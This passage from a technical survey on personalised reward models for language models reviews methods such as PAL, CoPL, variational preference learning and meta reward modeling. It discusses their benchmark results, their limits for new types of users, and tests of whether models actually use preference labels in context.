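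For a model to learn to use context, each user's choices must predict one another, so variety alone is not enough. If a persona's description doesn't mention diet, the labelling model might choose a vegan cake for that persona in one comparison and a steakhouse in the next, and the first choice would not help predict the second. Singh and colleagues fixed this by extending the descriptions. When GPT-4o could not tell which answer a persona would prefer, it picked one at random and added a sentence to the description that would lead a future labeller to the same choice. It then relabelled the persona's comparisons using the longer description.

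GPT-4o labeled the same pair for the same persona ten times, and the entropy of the labels was used to measure the effect. Entropy is 0 if all ten labels agree and about 0.69 nats if they split evenly. The entropy fell from 0.64 to 0.13 nats, roughly the difference between a 66–34 split and a 97–3 split.

Training on personas that follow their preferences consistently helps a model learn to use context. Suppose two equally common kinds of persona have opposite preferences. If each follows its preference in 66% of choices, a predictor that has seen one choice can get the next one right only 55% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing, so training barely rewards the model for using the context. If each follows its preference in 97% of choices, the predictor can be right 94% of the time.

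Singh and colleagues also checked how often users disagreed with one another and regenerated the data when disagreement was too high, because the model can apply what it learns from one user to another when they have something in common. This is sensible for training, but it removes the users least like the others, who are needed to test the model on new types of preferences. The resulting model suits people who fall within the range of its training users. Still, people in a small human study preferred its answers about 70% of the time.

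### Stating the preference in words

A user who knows what they want can state it directly instead of making choices. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, noticed that open models of the time were poor at adapting to stated preferences. They suspected this was because developers trained the models with one standard system message (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation), such as "You are a helpful assistant".

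Researchers trained Janus, a model with 7 billion parameters, to adapt its answers to preferences described in the system message. They started from four broad dimensions of preference (style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness) and wrote 107 specific values by hand. GPT-4 Turbo expanded these into nearly 800,000 values and combined them into 197,000 system messages, three for each of 66,000 instructions. It also wrote a training answer to suit each message. The researchers tested Janus on 921 system messages that were not in its training data. Human judges rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 66.4% of cases.

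In the researchers' ablation, GPT-4 Turbo scored versions of the model from 1 to 5. A version trained on generally helpful answers, without system messages, scored 3.88. Training on answers tailored to different preferences, but without the system messages that stated those preferences, raised the score to 4.01. Including the messages raised it to 4.17. Almost half the gain therefore came from better or more varied answers, not from training on stated preferences. The finished model's score also dropped only slightly when the researchers removed the system messages at test time, so the benchmark is a weak test of whether a model follows a stated preference.

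The 921 messages were not in the training data, but GPT-4 Turbo had generated so many values for that data that most of the preferences in the messages must have resembled ones in it. *SyRuP* (2026), a follow-up that trains a reward model on the Janus data and uses it to guide a language model during generation, calls the same benchmark "in-domain".

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, came closer to holding out preferences. They wrote 200 principles by hand, such as favouring clear language without jargon, and used 50 of them in a benchmark. Their reward model reads a principle, reasons about several answers and ranks them. They report that existing reward models did poorly on the benchmark and that theirs adapted to novel principles without retraining. However, all 200 principles fall into five categories (content, structure, tone, logic and style). Adapting to a held-out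 principle about tone is easier for a model that has trained on many others about tone.

### Preferences that reverse

Testing whether a model uses a stated preference requires comparisons in which the better answer can't be predicted without that preference. Pitis and colleagues built more than 20,000 of them. In one, a user requests an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One answer draws on nutrition and history, the other on the economics of the food industry. The dataset contains this comparison twice, once with a context that favours the first answer and once with a context that favours the second, so a model that ignores the context gets exactly one of the two right. On an older dataset, one model reached 95% accuracy without the context, and adding the context barely improved its accuracy.

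The data contains criteria and scenarios. A criterion states the feature that matters, for example "uses verified nutritional facts". A scenario describes a situation from which the model must infer that feature, such as a student writing the essay for a nutrition class. GPT-4 Turbo picked the right answer for 90.1% of criteria but only 74.8% of scenarios. A 7-billion-parameter reward model that Pitis and colleagues trained on other examples of the same kind reached 98.5% on criteria and 96.2% on scenarios.

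The gap between criteria and scenarios illustrates their split of the error into misjudging what the user is like and misjudging what such a user would prefer. The general version covers a model that is unsure of the context and spreads its belief over several possibilities $z$:

$$\big|\Delta - \hat\Delta\big| \;\le\; \sum_z p(z)\,\big|\Delta_z - \hat\Delta_z\big| \;+\; \sum_z \big|\hat\Delta_z\big|\,\big|p(z) - \hat p(z)\big|.$$

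As before, $\Delta$ is a true reward gap and $\hat\Delta$ is the model's estimate of it, while $p$ and $\hat p$ are the true and estimated probabilities of each context. The second sum weights the error in each context's probability by how strongly that context favours one of the answers, so these errors add little to the sum when the contexts involved barely favour either answer.

Developers can trade errors in guessing the context against errors in judging the answers by choosing how specific the context is. With no context, there is nothing to guess, and all the difficulty lies in judging the answers. If the context instead spells out the preferred answer, judging is trivial, but guessing the context is as hard as writing the answer. A user profile falls between these extremes, and the same profile has to serve for every question the user asks.

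Pitis and colleagues measured both errors on the same users. GPT-4 Turbo labelled their test comparisons according to five invented profiles. Their reward model then predicted the labels with no profile, with the true profile, or with one that GPT-4 Turbo had inferred from a few of the user's choices.

| Context given to the reward model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 52.8% |
| Profile inferred from 2 choices | 63.7% |
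| Profile inferred from 8 choices | 69.6% |
| Profile inferred from 32 choices | 76.2% |
| True profile | 80.3% |

Inferring the profile from eight choices, instead of being given it, lowers the model's accuracy by 10.7 points, and inferring it from 32 choices lowers accuracy by 4.1. Even with the true profile, the model is wrong 19.7% of the time. Some of this error must come from noise in the labels, because GPT-4 Turbo, scoring answers one at a time with the profile in the prompt, matched its own labels only 73.8% of the time. If most of the error is real, better inference about users would not fix the larger part of the problem. Five profiles are also very few, and the results differ a lot between them. For one profile, 32 choices gave only about half the improvement that the true profile did.

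Reward models in 2026 still have difficulty judging answers against a stated preference. For *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) collected four answers to each prompt in contrasting styles, then rewrote the prompt so that only one answer suited it. For example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery calls for a formal, terse answer, while a request for an explanation at a safety workshop for teenagers calls for a chatty one. The best of 24 reward models scored the right answer higher in 70.0% of pairs and ranked it first of four in 49.3% of cases, compared with 50% and 25% for guessing. If its errors on the three pairs for each prompt were independent, it would have ranked the right answer first only 34% of the time. Its errors therefore tend to fall on the same prompts, which suggests that it handles some preferences well and others badly.

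### Choices or descriptions for a new type of user?

A description in the prompt can convey a preference that is absent from preference training, provided the model can interpret the words. For example, the user discussed earlier always picks the answer that cites its sources, though nobody in the preference data cared about sources. The sentence "this user prefers answers that cite sources" removes nearly all the uncertainty about what she prefers. The model saw many citations in its general training text, so it has a fair chance of recognising the answers she wants.

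Her choices are much weaker evidence, because they may fit a more familiar preference equally well. If she chose answers for their sources and those answers were also longer, for example, she may seem to prefer long answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model may not even connect the labels "chosen" and "rejected" with the right answers. Choices also don't show how strongly she prefers one answer over another. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes adding response times, on the theory that people decide faster when their preference is strong.

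Pitis and colleagues came close to testing a new type of user whose preferences are stated in the prompt. They told reward models that the user wanted bad examples and that poor answers should score higher. Their reversal training data consists of reasonable preferences, so it is unlikely to include this one. They used comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. Without the instruction, their trained reward model agreed with the voters 77.2% of the time, so a model that followed the instruction perfectly should have agreed about 23% of the time. With the instruction, their model agreed 51.8% of the time, roughly halfway between those figures. The model they had started from, without the reversal training, agreed 64.8% of the time. Training on ordinary stated preferences therefore carried over in part to a very strange one, though GPT-4 Turbo, a larger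 general model, followed the instruction better, agreeing with the voters 39.3% of the time.

Stated preferences can be incomplete because many people can't say what they like until they see it. The model also has to judge which situations a stated preference applies to. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) tested whether models extend a preference to a new situation where the same underlying reason applies. The models did worse in the new situations than on the original preference, although reminding them to consider the user's preferences helped. *PairPref* (2026) found the opposite mistake in eight models, which applied a known preference even when they should have set it aside. For example, someone who loves very spicy food may not want to serve it to a guest who can't stand it.

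A system can also combine the two routes by turning a user's choices into words. FSPO's description step does this for each user, and *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) converts preference pairs into a written prompt, with instructions such as giving concrete numbers when the user asks for data. Users can read and correct this text, which they can't do with a pattern of choices. But the model must still write the right description, and FSPO trains that step to produce descriptions like those of its training users.

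A researcher could use the reviews task to measure how much this matters by training the model only on users who differ in whether they like positive or negative reviews, then testing it on users who care only about length. In half the tests, the prompt would contain eight of the user's choices, and in the other half it would contain the sentence "prefers short reviews" or "prefers long reviews". Testing on FSPO's interpolated users doesn't measure this, because both of their tastes were in the training data.

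## Can a new user be described as a mixture of known ones?

A list of past choices takes up room in the prompt, and the model has to interpret it again for every question. Many methods instead compress the choices into a short list of numbers that acts as the user's position in a space. Training on many users determines what each position means, so a new user only needs a position. A suitable one exists if her preference matches a training user's or falls between the preferences of several, but the method assigns her a position even when neither is true.

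### Encoding choices as a position

In variational preference learning, Poddar and colleagues train two networks together. An encoder reads a user's context pairs $C$ and outputs a probability distribution $q_\psi(z \mid C)$ over positions $z$. A reward model $r_\phi(x,y,z)$ then scores an answer for someone at position $z$. For each target pair, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q_\psi(z\mid C)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^+,z)-r_\phi(x,y^-,z)\big)\Big]\;-\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\psi(z\mid C)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

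The expectation is high when the positions the encoder infers from the context pairs also predict the user's other choices. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ penalises the encoder for producing distributions far from a fixed distribution $p(z)$. Without this penalty, the encoder could give each training user an isolated position, and a new user might be placed between these positions, where the reward model has not been trained.

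The encoder outputs a distribution because a few choices rarely determine a user's position. To train a policy, Poddar and colleagues sample positions from $p(z)$ and reward the policy for answers that suit each one. They also have to bound the rewards. Comparisons depend only on reward differences, so the scale of the learned rewards can vary widely between users, which makes it hard to train one policy for all of them.

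Kobalczyk and colleagues use a neural process, a network that learns to infer a whole function from a few examples of it. In the simpler version they present, the encoder outputs a single position:

$$z = h_2\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} h_1(y_j^+,y_j^-)\Big), \qquad r(y \mid C) = g(y,z).$$

Here $h_1$, $h_2$ and $g$ are networks, $N$ is the number of context pairs, and each $y$ includes its prompt. The average works for any number of pairs and does not depend on their order. For the policy, another network turns the context pairs into multipliers for the language model's parameters, so each user in effect gets a slightly different model.

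An encoder can fail to find the right position even for a user of a known type. *CoPL* tested Poddar and colleagues' method on a harder task than the original benchmark, with 10,000 simulated users of two types who each labelled eight pairs from a pool of nearly 26,000. On test pairs where the two types disagree, the method correctly predicted 50.3% of the choices of users it had trained on, which is no better than chance, and the unpersonalised baseline predicted 49.9%. The method's overall accuracy was 61% because it did better on pairs where both types agree.

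### Prototypes and similar users

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, start from the ideal-point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950. It assumes that each person has an ideal option in mind and prefers whichever real option is closer to it. PAL learns $K$ prototype ideal points $p_1,\dots,p_K$ and describes user $u$ as a weighted average of them:

$$a_u=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,p_k, \qquad w_{u,k}\ge 0, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}=1.$$

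PAL also learns the space in which it measures distance. In a variant called PAL-B, each prototype is a function that turns a prompt into a direction, and answers that point in that direction score higher. A user's reward is then exactly the weighted average of the prototypes' rewards. For a new user, the method learns only her $K$ weights and keeps everything else fixed.

On summaries of Reddit posts, Chen and colleagues claim that PAL beats the previous best method, P-DPO, by 1.7 percentage points for seen users and 36 for unseen ones. PAL scored 92.8% on seen users and 91.6% on unseen ones, compared with 91.1% and 55.3% for P-DPO.

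The 36 points are less impressive because all the unseen users belonged to known types. The seen users were ten annotators, whom an earlier paper had divided into a majority that prefers longer summaries and a minority that prefers shorter ones. For the unseen users, Chen and colleagues took 31 other annotators, randomly assigned 70% of them to prefer longer summaries and the rest to prefer shorter ones, and relabelled their comparisons to match, so none of the annotators' own preferences remained. PAL used two prototypes, one for each type. It learned each new user's weights from 10 comparisons, and using 100 raised its accuracy by only 0.3 points, as one would expect if the only thing to learn about each user is whether they prefer longer or shorter summaries.

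P-DPO treats all unseen users alike, so it could not use those 10 comparisons. It scored almost the same as an ordinary unpersonalised model, which got 55.4%. Always predicting the longer summary would have scored about 70%, so PAL's advantage over the best rule that ignores the user is closer to 22 points than 36.

Cai and colleagues later tested PAL on annotators' real choices from the same collection of Reddit summaries. PAL scored 65.9% on unseen users, while the unpersonalised baseline scored 67.8%. The drop from PAL's earlier 91.6% may have more than one cause, because Cai and colleagues ran most methods on fixed features from an existing reward model, whereas the earlier result also involved training the underlying language model.

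The method in *CoPL* borrows positions from similar users and doesn't fit anything for a new user. It first builds a graph that links training users to the answers they preferred or rejected, and learns a vector $e_u$ for each user from that graph. It then finds training users who preferred some of the same answers as the newcomer, and averages their vectors:

$$e_{\text{new}}=\sum_u \omega_u e_u, \qquad \omega_u=\frac{\exp(\gamma_u/\kappa)}{\sum_v \exp(\gamma_v/\kappa)}.$$

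The score $\gamma_u$ is the log-probability that training user $u$ would have made all of the newcomer's choices, and $\kappa$ controls how much extra weight the best matches get in the average. The weights $\omega_u$ add up to 1 even if no training user is much like the newcomer.

This works well for new users whose types appear in the training data. With 100 such users spread evenly over the four types, CoPL reached 61.6% accuracy, compared with 55.7% for the unpersonalised baseline and 61.3% for separate reward models for each type, chosen using the user's true type. Fitting a new user's vector to her 16 comparisons without requiring it to be an average of other users' vectors lowered CoPL's accuracy to 59.2%. When a new user resembles the training users, this constraint reduces overfitting to her few comparisons.

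### Shared reward functions with personal weights

Reward factorisation gives each user a weighted sum of $K$ shared reward functions, and the weights may be negative:

$$r_u(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y).$$

One function might measure brevity and another warmth, but the functions are learned in training and need not have such clear meanings. PReF, which did worse than the unpersonalised baseline on unseen PersonalLLM users, works this way, as does LoRe, another early method. Both have to fit a new user's weights from very few comparisons. Cai and colleagues' meta reward modeling tries to make this easier by using MAML, a meta-learning algorithm, to learn a good starting point for the weights.

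Training has an inner and an outer loop. The inner loop imitates the arrival of a new user. It starts from shared weights $w_0$ and takes one gradient step on that user's context pairs. For the Bradley–Terry loss, the step works out as

$$w_u = w_0+\alpha\sum_{j}(1-p_j)\big(\phi(x_j,y_j^+)-\phi(x_j,y_j^-)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $\phi$ is the vector of all $K$ functions, and $p_j$ is the probability that the starting weights give to the choice the user actually made. A choice that $w_0$ already predicts with confidence hardly changes the weights. A surprising choice moves them toward the functions on which the chosen answer scored higher.

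The outer loop tests the adapted weights on the same user's target pairs, then adjusts $w_0$ and the functions $\phi_k$ so that the inner step would have worked better. For a new user, only the inner step runs. Cai and colleagues used 10% of each training user's comparisons as context pairs and the rest as target pairs, and set $K$ to 2.

The outer loop also gives more weight to users whom the model still predicts badly after adaptation. If $L_u$ is the loss on user $u$'s target pairs, the outer loop minimises

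$$\sum_u \sigma\!\left(\frac{L_u-\tau}{\gamma}\right)L_u,$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that separates the hardest users in a batch from the rest (the hardest half, in the main experiments), and $\gamma$ controls how sharply the weight changes around it. Suppose a batch contains two users with losses of 0.9 and 0.5. With $\tau=0.7$ and $\gamma=0.5$, their weights are 0.60 and 0.40, so the harder user counts one and a half times as much. Stronger emphasis backfired. Concentrating on the hardest 10% of users lowered overall accuracy and didn't help the worst-served users either. One likely reason is that a high loss can mean an unusual taste or merely careless answers, and the formula treats both the same.

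Cai and colleagues report these accuracies, averaged over 20 random splits of the users. The Reddit columns are for training with 100 comparisons per user.

| Method | PRISM, seen | PRISM, unseen | Reddit, seen | Reddit, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpersonalised baseline | 64.3% | 64.2% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Group preference optimization | 64.2% | 64.2% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| Variational preference learning | 64.6% | 64.0% | 67.6% | 67.7% |
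| PAL | 61.7% | 61.4% | 65.8% | 65.9% |
| LoRe | 63.0% | 63.1% | 68.1% | 68.6% |
| Meta reward modeling, older features | 64.8% | 64.9% | 68.7% | 69.0% |
| Meta reward modeling, newer features | 65.3% | 65.2% | 69.6% | 69.6% |

Cai and colleagues write that most personalised methods offer "only limited improvements" over the unpersonalised baseline. On PRISM, none of the four earlier methods in the table beats that baseline for unseen users. Meta reward modeling does, but the last row overstates its advantage, because that version uses features from a newer reward model than most of the other methods do. With the older features, its lead over the baseline for unseen users is 0.7 points on PRISM and 1.2 on Reddit.

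Some of that lead may not come from personalisation. With a single shared function, $r_u = w_u\phi_1$, so every user with a positive weight ranks all answers in the same order. Cai and colleagues found that adding a second function improved accuracy only slightly, and that adding more improved it by almost nothing. A nearly unpersonalised ranking therefore accounts for most of the method's accuracy. The method does adapt to some extent, since accuracy on unseen users rose steadily as they supplied more comparisons. Scoring the model at $w_0$, before it sees any context, would show how much the adaptation contributes.

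The robust objective has a small measured effect. With the older features, it raised accuracy on unseen PRISM users from 64.5% to 64.9%, and from 37.2% to 37.9% for the worst-served tenth of them. Luck could explain why accuracy for that tenth is below 50%. If the model predicted every user's choices with 65% accuracy, and each user had nine test comparisons (about as many as in Lee and colleagues' PRISM test), the worst tenth would average 37% by chance alone, the worst fifth 42% and the worst half 53%. Cai and colleagues measured 38%, 44% and 53%, so we can't tell from these results whether the worst-served users have unusual preferences or just had unlucky test questions.

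### What the shared functions leave out

Suppose the two learned functions measure brevity and warmth, and the new user is the one who always picks the answer with better citations. For any pair of answers, let $b$, $h$ and $c$ be the differences between them in brevity, warmth and quality of citation. The sign of $c$ determines her choice. The model can only predict it from

$$\hat\Delta = w_1 b + w_2 h.$$

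Fitting the weights to her choices finds the combination of brevity and warmth that best approximates her preference for citations. Geometrically, this projects her preference onto the plane that the two functions span. If neither brevity nor warmth is related to citations, the best weights are zero and the model predicts her choices no better than chance. If better-cited answers tend to be longer, $w_1$ becomes negative and the model again treats her preference for citations as a preference for long answers.

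We can calculate the most that she could gain from this. Assume that the three differences follow a joint normal distribution centred on zero, and let $R$ be the correlation between $c$ and the best combination of $b$ and $h$. The highest possible accuracy on her choices is

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin R}{\pi}.$$

The model gets 50% of pairs right when $R=0$, 67% when $R=0.5$ and 80% when $R=0.8$. Suppose the model's only clue to how well an answer is cited is its length, and the two have a correlation of 0.5. The better-cited answer is then the shorter one in a third of pairs, and the model gets all of those pairs wrong.

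More comparisons can't fix this, because they only make the estimates of $w_1$ and $w_2$ more precise. Ten choices may be too few to show whether she likes long answers. But even after ten thousand, the model's accuracy will still be 67%, because the best possible weights still combine two functions that don't measure what she cares about.

The guarantee that Chen and colleagues prove for unseen users has the same gap. For a simplified version of PAL, they compare the learned prototypes with the best possible set of $K$ prototypes and show that the extra loss on new users is at most of order

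$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2+DK^2}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{K}{m}},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. $D$ is the dimension of the features, $N$ the number of training users, and $m$ the number of comparisons per user. More training users shrink one term and more comparisons shrink the other. But the bound does not limit the loss of the best $K$ prototypes themselves, which may be large for some users. It also assumes that new users come from the same distribution as the training users.

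A simulation in the same paper shows how much accuracy PAL can lose when it has too few prototypes. Chen and colleagues generated 100 users of three types in a two-dimensional space. PAL predicted 72% of choices with one prototype, 84% with two and 91% with three. In their plots for two prototypes, one prototype settled near a true type and the other about halfway between the remaining two. The model couldn't represent either of those two types properly, even though users of both types were in the training data.

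Mixtures work better for users who combine known traits in new ways, provided the model has learned each trait separately. If it has one function for brevity and another for warmth, it can serve a user who wants short, warm answers by giving both a positive weight, even if no training user had those weights. It might not be able to serve her if its functions were instead for "short and cold" and "long and warm".

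### Why averages are narrower still

PAL and CoPL describe a new user as a weighted average of prototypes, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Such an average is called a convex combination, and the set of all of them is the convex hull of the prototypes. With two prototypes, the hull is the line segment between them, whereas unrestricted weights can produce any point in the plane that the prototypes span.

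When rewards are averaged, as in PAL-B, the user's reward gap between answers $A$ and $B$ is

$$r_u(A)-r_u(B)=\sum_k w_{u,k}\big(r_k(A)-r_k(B)\big).$$

If every prototype prefers $A$ to $B$, each term in the sum is zero or positive and at least one is positive, so the model must predict that the user prefers $A$, whatever choices the user has made. The same holds for the scores that CoPL computes from its graph, where the training users whose vectors it averages act as the prototypes.

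For example, suppose one prototype likes short, warm answers and the other likes long, warm answers:

$$r_1 = \text{brevity}+\text{warmth}, \qquad r_2 = -\text{brevity}+\text{warmth}.$$

Suppose a new user finds warmth irritating and doesn't care about length. Unrestricted weights can describe her exactly, since $-\tfrac12 r_1-\tfrac12 r_2=-\text{warmth}$. But both prototypes give warmth a weight of $+1$, so any weighted average of them does too. Whichever answers she chooses, the model still scores warm answers higher and can only adjust the weight it gives to length.

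Averages of ideal points also can't represent users whose tastes are more extreme than every prototype's. If the prototypes' ideal lengths are 50 and 300 words, the model assigns a user who wants 20-word answers an ideal length of at least 50. Given a choice between answers of 20 and 60 words, she picks the shorter one, but the model predicts the longer one because 60 is closer to 50 than 20 is.

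Chen and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that PAL "will not generalize to new users who fall outside the convex hull". Common benchmarks seldom reveal this limit because their users are constructed to fall inside the hull. Each PersonalLLM user is a convex combination of the same ten reward models, so ten prototypes could in principle represent every user. In PAL's Reddit test, every unseen user exactly matches one of the two user types in the training data.

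Neither limit applies to encoders in its exact form, because a neural network can combine a position and an answer in ways that aren't simple sums. The reward models it can produce form a curved surface instead of a flat plane, but the surface still has no more dimensions than $z$ has numbers. Training also shapes the surface only around the positions of training users. The network may well have features that detect citations, but if no training user's choices depended on citations, no position would correspond to a preference for them, except by accident.

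### Can more functions widen the space?

With fifty functions instead of two, one of them might well track citations. Cai and colleagues found that extra functions add almost nothing, but their test users came from the same pool as their training users. A function that mattered to one person in 500 would hardly change the average for that pool, so their finding doesn't rule out that more functions would help.

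A more serious difficulty is where the extra functions would come from. Training adjusts the functions to better predict training users' choices. If those users differ only in how much they value brevity and warmth, a third function has nothing consistent to learn and will fit noise or duplicate the other two. More functions help only if the training users also differ in other ways, or if something else makes the extra functions distinct.

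Developers could choose the functions themselves, for instance by including one that scores citations. This works for the preferences they think of. Chen and colleagues designed PAL to avoid such a top-down list because they consider people's preferences more complex than the axes designers specify.

The other possibility is to use the language model's own features as the functions. Cai and colleagues start from features based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which represents each answer by 4,096 numbers. Some combination of these features probably separates cited answers from uncited ones, because the model learned them from a huge range of text, not just the training users' preferences. Giving a new user her own weight for each of the 4,096 features could describe her far more accurately than using two functions.

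However, she would have to supply enough comparisons to fit the weights. In the linear case that Chen and colleagues analyse, and given enough training users, the number of comparisons needed from each person grows in proportion to $K$ (here 2) with prototypes and to $D$ (here 4,096) without them. A method can adapt after ten choices because data from its training users has already ruled out almost every preference a person might have. The method is therefore efficient for people like those users and unreliable for anyone else. Meta reward modeling eases this trade-off by starting from good initial weights, but it learns those weights from the same training users.

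Developers can also update the space after deployment. Chen and colleagues propose, as future work, learning new prototypes continually as new users arrive. If enough people who care about citations supplied comparisons, the system could add a prototype for them, and later users with the same taste would need to make only a few choices for the system to match them to it. But those later users would be a known type, because their preference would already be in the training data. Before the update, the first people with that preference would still get answers suited to other preferences, however many comparisons they supplied.

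## Do models follow the preferences in the context or rely on shortcuts?

A context pair contains a question, two answers, and labels that mark one answer as chosen and the other as rejected. To learn what a user prefers, a model has to connect the labels with the answers. However, it can often fit its training data using only the questions and answers.

Suppose half the training users are parents, who ask about children, and half are students, who ask about exams. Nine in ten parents always pick the shorter answer, and nine in ten students always pick the longer one. A model that looks only at the topics of the questions can predict "short" for parents and "long" for students and be right 90% of the time, compared with 50% for a model that ignores the context. It would also be right 90% of the time on a random group of held-out users, so it would seem to have adapted to them. But it would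 get every choice wrong for a parent who likes long answers, even if she picked the long answer in all of her context pairs.

According to *DynaCF* (2026), ordinary reward models also rely on shortcuts, such as rewarding length, formatting and confident wording instead of quality. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) checked for shortcuts by paraphrasing the answers in its test. The reward models still preferred the same answers, so they probably weren't relying on stock phrases. Paraphrasing the answers doesn't test whether a model uses the labels in the context.

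### Memorising the training tasks

Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, described how meta-learning can fail in this way. In one example, a network must predict how far an object in a picture is rotated from its standard position. Each object is a task, and the network gets a few example pictures with the correct angles. The standard position is arbitrary, so for a new object the network can only learn it from the examples. But if there are few training objects, the network can memorise the standard position of each one, recognise the object in the test picture and ignore the examples. It then does well in training and fails on new objects.

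They call this complete memorisation and define it as

$$I(\hat y;\, D \mid x, \theta) = 0,$$

where $D$ is the set of examples, $x$ the test input, $\hat y$ the prediction and $\theta$ the model's parameters. Mutual information, $I$, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If it is zero here, changing the examples doesn't affect the prediction. Yin and colleagues also imagine a system that recommends prescriptions and treats each patient as a task. If it memorised its training patients and ignored medical histories, it would serve a new patient no better than a model trained on everyone's pooled data, which is the unpersonalised baseline in this setting.

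Researchers usually prevent memorisation by making the tasks mutually exclusive, which means that no single function can solve them all. In image classification, for example, they randomly renumber the classes in each task. Yin and colleagues wanted a method that also works when this is impossible, so they added a penalty to the training loss:

$$\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,r(\theta)\big).$$

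Here $q(\theta)$ is the learned distribution of the weights and $r(\theta)$ is a fixed one. The penalty applies only to weights that don't take part in adaptation. Storing facts about the training tasks in those weights increases the penalty, so the model does better by getting them from the examples. Without the penalty, standard methods sometimes performed close to chance on new tasks.

With preferences, a model can use the context and still ignore the labels. Let $T$ be the text of the context pairs and $L$ their labels. A model is label-blind if

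$$I(\hat y;\, L \mid T, x, \theta) = 0.$$

Mutually exclusive tasks don't prevent this. They force the model to use something in the context, but that may be the text.

### Recognising a task or learning one

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) distinguishes two ways a model can use the examples in its prompt. In task recognition, the examples show the model which familiar task it faces. In task learning, the model picks up a new link between inputs and labels. If a prompt contains film reviews marked "positive" or "negative", the model can recognise that it should judge sentiment even if the reviews were labelled at random. If the labels are arbitrary symbols, it has to learn what they mean from the examples.

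Min and colleagues reported in 2022 that giving the examples in a prompt random labels hurt performance surprisingly little, which suggested that models mostly use the examples to recognise a task rather than to learn it. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* found the same in smaller models, but random labels did more harm with larger models and more examples. Task learning improved with model size and the number of examples, while task recognition did not.

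*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reversed the labels instead of randomising them. In many model families, this lowered the accuracy of large models, because they followed the reversed labels, but did not lower the accuracy of small ones. There were exceptions, including a dataset on which even small models followed the reversed labels. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that random labels also made the models' probabilities worse, which accuracy alone can miss. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reported that every model it tested, including models with only about 1.3 billion parameters, learned reversed labels on one group of classification tasks.

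A model can serve a user of a known type by recognising that type, but it has to learn the preferences of a new type. When users of different types answer the same questions, only their choices distinguish them, so the model needs the preference labels even to recognise a known type.

### The flip test

Wang and colleagues tested whether reward models use the preference labels in their context. They trained models that read four preference pairs in the prompt, then swapped the labels "chosen" and "rejected" in some or all of the pairs without changing the text. Averaged over three datasets and two base models, the flip rate (the share of initially correct predictions that changed after the swap) was only 14.05%.

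The models did use the context, however. On UF-P-2, the benchmark with two opposed types of user, adding context pairs raised Qwen2.5-0.5B's accuracy on the training comparisons from 48.44% to 97.06%, and Llama 3.2 1B's from 49.55% to 99.81%. On new questions from the same two types of user, the models with context pairs scored only 53.33% and 51.88%, respectively.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on cues such as the questions a user had asked before. On UF-P-2, those questions can't reveal the user's type, because the context pairs for both types come from the same pool of 100. But they can identify individual training examples, because there are about 3.9 million ways to choose four pairs from 100, so almost no two examples share the same four. A model could memorise which answer goes with each set of context questions without using the labels. If each example kept the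 same four pairs throughout training, this would explain why accuracy was nearly perfect in training and close to chance in testing. Singh and colleagues draw new context pairs each time training returns to a user, which makes this kind of memorisation much harder.

Wang and colleagues also added an instruction, in both training and testing, that explained the labels and told the model to pay attention to them. With the Qwen model, the flip rate rose from 6.83% to 8.98% on UF-P-2 but fell from 20.82% to 8.17% on UF-P-4, which has four types of user. Accuracy on UF-P-4 also fell, from 60.46% to 58.80%.

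On UF-P-2, ordinary accuracy already shows whether a model uses the labels. Suppose researchers test each target pair once for each type, with the same context text and opposite labels. Let $a$ be the share of target pairs for which the model is right about both types, and $b$ the share for which it is wrong about both. For the remaining pairs it makes the same prediction for both types, so it is right about one of them. Its accuracy is therefore

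$$a + \frac{1-a-b}{2} = \frac12 + \frac{a-b}{2}.$$

A model that ignores the labels has $a=b=0$ and scores 50%, so a model must use the labels to score higher on average. The flip test is more useful on datasets such as UF-P-4, where users agree about many pairs and a model can score above 50% without using the labels.

### When a model should resist a reversal

A low flip rate can be reasonable if very few users have the preferences that the reversed choices suggest. Suppose 99% of users prefer factually correct answers and 1% prefer incorrect ones, perhaps because they are writing a quiz. Each user follows their preference in 88% of choices. If someone picks the incorrect answer twice, the probability that they prefer incorrect answers is only 35%, because the choices may have been slips. The best prediction is still that they will pick the correct answer next time, but a flip test with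 two context pairs would count that prediction as a failure. After four such choices the probability is 97%, and the prediction should change.

Wang and colleagues guarded against this by keeping a reversed context only if at least one user in the dataset would have made those choices, and only if every such user would also prefer the other target answer. On UF-P-2, reversing all the choices of a user who cares about honesty produces exactly the choices of a user who cares about helpfulness, who is just as common. A model with an accurate prior should change its prediction every time, so the objection doesn't explain the 6.83% flip rate there.

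Ambiguity in the context may explain part of the result on PersonalLLM, where each user is a mixture of ten reward models. Each reversed context had to match at least one user in the dataset, but other mixtures could fit the same four choices and still prefer the original target answer. A model that allowed for those mixtures might reasonably keep its prediction after the reversal.

The same safeguard limits what a high flip rate can show. A model only has to tell two familiar types apart to pass on UF-P-2, so passing doesn't show that it could learn a new one.

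### Encoders can lose the labels too

In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found a related failure in variational preference learning, which encodes a user's choices as a position. They reversed every context pair to create a fictitious user with opposite tastes, then compared the two users' positions.

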